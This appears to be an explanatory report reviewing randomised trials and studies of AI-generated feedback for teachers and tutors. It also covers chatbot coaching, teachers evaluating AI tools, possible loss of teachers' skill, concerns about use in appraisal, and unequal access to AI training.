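The best evidence is on AI feedback about classroom talk, because software can transcribe a lesson and count what the teacher does. Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University has led several randomised trials of this feedback.

*Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 study of volunteer instructors on a free online programming course. It measured uptake, or building on what a student has said, for example by rephrasing it or asking a follow-up question. All the instructors could look up feedback on their uptake, and a random half also got email reminders to do so. Uptake was 7% higher in the reminded group, and the estimated gain was 13% for instructors who checked the feedback because of a reminder. The increase came from techniques such as follow-up questions, not from repeating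 students' words.

*Automated Feedback Improves Teachers' Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, by Demszky, Liu and colleagues, reports the next trial, in which mathematics and science teachers in ordinary Utah schools recorded lessons with an app called TeachFX. The feedback concerned focusing questions, which ask students to explain their thinking, such as "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" rather than "What is the slope of this line?" Every teacher got the app's standard report on each lesson, and a randomly chosen group also got a weekly email with the number of focusing questions they had asked and up to three of the best. This group asked 4.6 more focusing questions an hour than the others, although only 53% to 65% of them opened the email in a given week.

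Despite its name, the feedback was not fully automated, since two experienced mathematics coaches picked the best questions from the software's list. The count of focusing questions was also rough. On test examples, 80% of the questions the software flagged were focusing questions, but it found only 55% of all the focusing questions present. At these rates, a teacher whose email reported six had probably asked about nine.

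The newest results come from *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The trial ran in spring 2024 on Schoolhouse.world, a free platform where volunteers, mostly high school students, tutor small groups for the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test. After a session, tutors saw their share of the talk, the proportion of learners who took part, and moments from their own transcript. About every other session, they also got suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo. Some learners also received feedback showing how the talk was split between learners and the tutor.

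| | Programming course | Utah schools | SAT tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2021 | 2022–23 | Spring 2024 |
| Who taught | 1,136 volunteers | 224 teachers | 1,030 volunteers |
| Change in teaching | Uptake up 7% | Focusing questions up 20% | Invitations to share ideas up 8%, uptake up 9% |
| Change for students | Signs of higher satisfaction and more assignments completed | No clear change in talk or reasoning, and results not measured | Spoken reasoning up 15%, practice test scores unchanged |

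Some of the percentage changes are small in absolute terms. Learners in the tutoring trial's control group reasoned aloud about 1.6 times an hour, so a 15% increase is about one extra instance every four hours. Tutors did about 91% of the talking whether or not they received feedback, and giving learners feedback too had no further effect on the talk.

Interviews help to explain why. Of the 17 tutors, 10 said getting learners to engage was the hardest part of tutoring. One tutor asked questions that nobody answered and did not like to pick on individuals. A learner who tried to talk more found it barely changed the group's figure, and he preferred to listen to the tutor.

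The interviews also suggest that tutors mostly picked up tips. Three of them independently described replacing "any questions?" with "what questions do you have?", an example the researchers had written into GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. But 12 of the 17 had paid no attention to the highlighted moments from their own sessions, which gave them a chance to judge their teaching for themselves. A good tip is useful, particularly to a 17-year-old tutor, but following it is weaker evidence of learning than spotting a missed opportunity without help.

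### Whether students gained

Before the Utah teachers received any feedback, students reasoned aloud more in classes where the teacher asked more focusing questions (a correlation of 0.61). But when the feedback led teachers to ask more of these questions, student reasoning did not clearly rise. The teachers who asked many focusing questions from the start may also have done other things that got students to reason.

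The Utah result is also too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The best estimate was a 23% increase in student reasoning, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 55%. The software transcribed only 41% of student talk on average. The 15% rise in the tutoring trial is within the Utah margin of error, so the two results don't conflict.

The tutoring trial's test results are more precise, and are consistent with a gain of at most about half a percentage point on practice tests. Four weeks is a short time for better questions to affect scores, and the tests varied in form. However, a smaller pilot on the same platform had found higher scores when tutors and learners both received feedback, and the larger trial did not reproduce this.

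Demszky and colleagues do cite one trial in which students gained. When novice tutors received expert-like suggestions during sessions, their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of lower-rated tutors gained most. That is encouraging, especially since the AI assistant in the Turkish trial seemed to harm the students of weaker teachers. However, the tutors may have improved only while the suggestions were on the screen. Removing the suggestions for a few sessions would show how much the tutors had learned.

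### ChatGPT as a coach, and coaches with AI

A teacher can also paste a lesson transcript into a chatbot and ask for advice. *AI-enhanced coaching* (Hill, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) describes how Heather Hill, a Harvard professor, did this with ChatGPT 5.1 for three mathematics lessons that experts had rated as low, medium and high in quality.

ChatGPT analysed the weak lesson well. The teacher wanted students to draw pie charts but set a task about how many pizzas a class of 17 would need, and ChatGPT identified the mismatch, as the experts had. Its analysis of the middling lesson was mostly sound, but it recommended teaching the rule "move the decimal point two places left", whereas Hill's team wanted the teacher to explain that a percentage and a decimal can express the same share of a whole.

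ChatGPT did worst on the best lesson, in which students matched sets of data to suitable graphs. It criticised the teacher for accepting several correct answers, although some tasks had more than one. It also recommended step-by-step directions, which would have left students less to work out. When Hill asked it to use her team's observation rubric, the analysis improved but the ratings became too harsh.

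The test covered only three lessons, and another run might have produced different comments. But the pattern is worrying, and it fits the evidence that models can give higher ratings to teaching from which students learn less. Teachers with weak lessons would get sensible advice, but the feedback might discourage teachers who leave students to think from continuing to do so.

Hill and colleagues have also given the AI's counts to human coaches. In 2024, nine coaches used M-Powering Teachers, a platform that marks features of a lesson transcript such as focusing questions, in 41 conversations with teachers. One coach saw that student reasoning did not always follow a teacher's focusing questions, so the coach and teacher searched the transcript for the cause. Others compared how much students said after "why", "what" and "how" questions. This is much closer to reflective practice than following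 a tip, because the teacher and coach use the counts to raise questions and then look for the answers themselves.

When the software labelled a moment wrongly, some coaches discussed why the label didn't fit, which helped the teacher understand the term. More than half of the coaches said the platform saved them time, although two saved less than they had expected. The pilot had no comparison group and did not measure changes in teaching. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, scheduled to end in June 2026, compares two models of coaching for mathematics teachers and includes student achievement among its outcomes.

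### Questions, stories and practice

The form of the feedback may affect whether a teacher thinks it through. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a chatbot for university instructors. The Socratic version asks short questions, and the narrative version gives long answers with examples and stories. If a lecturer complained that students don't do the reading, the Socratic version might ask what happens in class to a student who hasn't done it. The narrative version might describe a lecturer who opens each class with a short quiz.

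The 41 instructors engaged more with the Socratic version but preferred the narrative one for advice they could act on. Less experienced instructors who were optimistic about AI tended to favour the Socratic version, while more experienced and cautious ones favoured the narrative. This is a little surprising, since novices might be expected to want answers. Perhaps experienced instructors have already asked themselves the obvious questions and want new ideas.

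The comparison has a serious weakness. The Socratic version ran on a fine-tuned Llama 2 and the narrative version on ChatGPT, so differences in model quality could explain some of the preferences. The Socratic version was also designed for short, frequent exchanges, so more engagement with it does not necessarily mean more thought. Nobody observed the instructors' teaching afterwards.

*TeachUp* (2026) offers better evidence of learning. Its tool has early-career teachers watch classroom videos, gives AI hints about strategies they may have overlooked, and sets practice tasks. With the tool, teachers received higher scores from expert raters for applying those strategies to a new teaching task (p = 0.003). Their scores for general teaching competence also rose, but chance could explain the increase. Some participants chose to watch the whole video before answering any questions, then used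 the hints to find what they had missed. Like scoring an essay before seeing the AI's score, this lets teachers compare the AI's reading with their own.

Another project will give teachers feedback on what they notice in students' thinking. According to EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, Molly Fisher of Rowan University studies "professional noticing", in which a teacher attends to what a student does, interprets what it shows about their understanding, and decides what to ask next. Teachers will write responses to classroom videos, and Fisher's team will score these and train models on the scores. The team hopes to send each teacher a report within a day. Testing starts in spring 2027, so there are no results yet. The project is promising because it aims to assess the teacher's judgement directly, whereas a count of questions only measures what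 the teacher said.

### Teachers assessing AI tools together

Teachers can also improve their judgement by evaluating the AI. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes a two-day meeting in June 2025 at which 61 American mathematics educators tried out AI tools and wrote their own rubrics for them. They produced more than 200 criteria, which the researchers grouped as practical, equitable, flexible and rigorous.

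Some criteria conflicted. A tool that adapts work to each student may treat students unequally, and one that lets a teacher change everything takes longer to use. Only 3% of the criteria described AI as a coach for the teacher, while the vast majority described it as an assistant that carries out the teacher's goals. One breakout session dealt with feedback to teachers, so some participants had come across the idea of AI as a coach. But they were writing rubrics for classroom tools, which may have led them to think of assistants.

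Demszky and colleagues credit the meeting's success to time for discussion, hands-on work with the tools and rubrics, peers with different views, new knowledge about AI, and an atmosphere where people felt safe to disagree. Their surveys, interviews and recorded discussions show how teachers reasoned and what they valued, but not whether they became better at spotting a bad tool. The group was also fairly positive about AI, with 74% describing themselves as not sceptical.

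A school could do something similar in an hour. Each teacher would rate the same AI-written worksheet alone, then compare scores and reasons with colleagues. This resembles the calibration meetings that raised agreement between SciEval's annotators. Many schools already have suitable groups, called professional learning communities, in which teachers meet regularly to improve their work. *AI-Powered Professional Learning Communities* (Schmitt, 2026) is a trial of AI feedback for these groups, registered in September.

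### Whether teachers lose the skill of judging

Teachers who leave judgements to AI may instead become worse at making them. Unlike over-reliance, this loss of skill would remain after they stopped using AI.

Much of the concern is conjecture based on other occupations. Scientific American (2026) quotes an expert who expects that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding if they lack hands-on experience, and that the same could happen in accounting and law. It is plausible that trainee teachers, too, would never learn to judge a lesson plan if an AI rater always did it for them.

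In randomised experiments outside teaching, people who worked with AI for only 10 to 15 minutes gave up on tasks more often than people who worked without it. This short-term loss of persistence is far from showing that experienced teachers would lose their ability to read a lesson plan. The Turkish trial doesn't settle the question either, because it measured students' motivation and results, not their teachers' skill.

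The best direct evidence from teachers points the other way. *Reproducibility package for Not Faster, But Better* (Lopez, Glave and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial with 1,269 sixth-grade teachers in Lima, Peru. The treatment group received one day of training, a Microsoft Copilot licence and eight months of light follow-up. Unlike the teachers in the English trials, they saved no time on any core task, but they wrote markedly better prompts and were better at catching weak AI output. Older teachers, who started furthest behind, improved most.

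The trial reported in *Not Faster, but Better* (Glave, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) has several strengths. It covered all 390 public schools in metropolitan Lima that offer sixth grade, and evaluators graded the prompts without knowing which teachers had written them. But teachers got the training and the licence together, so the trial can't show whether the licence alone would have the same effect. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute was one of the funders. The survey also tested teachers on example scenarios, and recognising weak AI output is not the same as judging a lesson without AI.

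A proper test of skill loss would have teachers rate a set of lessons unaided, give half the teachers an AI rater for a year, and then have everyone rate a new set unaided. If the AI group's ratings had moved further from the experts', that would indicate a loss of skill. There seems to be no such test with teachers, so schools that worry about skill loss could have teachers judge some lessons without AI and record how well they do.

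### Feedback for growth and data for appraisal

Teachers may use feedback differently if their employer can see it. Some teachers in the Utah trial worried about this even though TeachFX promised that the feedback was private. Three of the 13 people interviewed described hesitation over privacy or links to evaluation, and one instructional coach reported that teachers wondered, "Can it be accessed by principals?"

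If a school tells staff that their weekly count of focusing questions will go into their appraisal, a teacher could raise the count by adding "why?" to questions that don't need it, or by recording only the lessons that suit the measure. The teacher would then learn less from the count about their own teaching. They would also have a good reason not to record the lesson that went wrong, which is usually the one most worth discussing.

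Of the 13 people interviewed in Utah, 12 said that inaccurate transcripts discouraged them from using the feedback. A teacher can ignore a wrongly transcribed sentence in a private report, but errors are more serious in an appraisal, where the same software might miss quiet students at the back and record that nobody spoke.

Human appraisal is also imperfect. Demszky and colleagues' study of the programming course cites research showing that principals tend to give overly generous feedback in formal evaluations, perhaps to avoid conflict. A school that therefore sees automated data as a fairer alternative still can't assume that the trials' results would hold for compulsory monitoring, because the trials tested private feedback given to willing users, many of them volunteers.

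Government Technology describes an AI tool from the University of Virginia that gives early-career teachers feedback based on a measure that supervisors normally use to score them. The feedback does not go on their performance reports, so teachers can use it to prepare for a real observation. Its value depends on the school continuing to keep it off those reports after the pilot ends. It would be safer for teachers to control the recordings and choose which parts to share with a coach, as Demszky and colleagues suggest after the Utah trial.

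### Unequal access to training

RAND's *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 67% of US districts with few poor students had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of districts with many. Training has spread quickly since then, so both figures are probably higher now, and the gap may have changed.

The quality of training also depends on money. *AI Academy* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme at a private American university in which ten facilitators ran five sessions for 25 instructors. The instructors rated their own knowledge of AI higher afterwards, though only 16 completed the final survey. Few state schools could afford two facilitators for every five participants. Lima's one-day course is a more realistic model for them, and it narrowed the gap in skill between older and younger teachers.

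Automated feedback could in principle help the schools with the least support. Human coaching costs more than $3,000 per teacher per year, according to Hill and colleagues, and only about 40% of American schools offered it in 2017, the most recent year for which Demszky and colleagues cite figures. But 12 of the 13 people interviewed in Utah said support from a person, such as a coach or a group of colleagues, helped them trust, understand and use the software. A school without a coach may get much less from the same app unless it sets aside time for teachers to discuss the results together.
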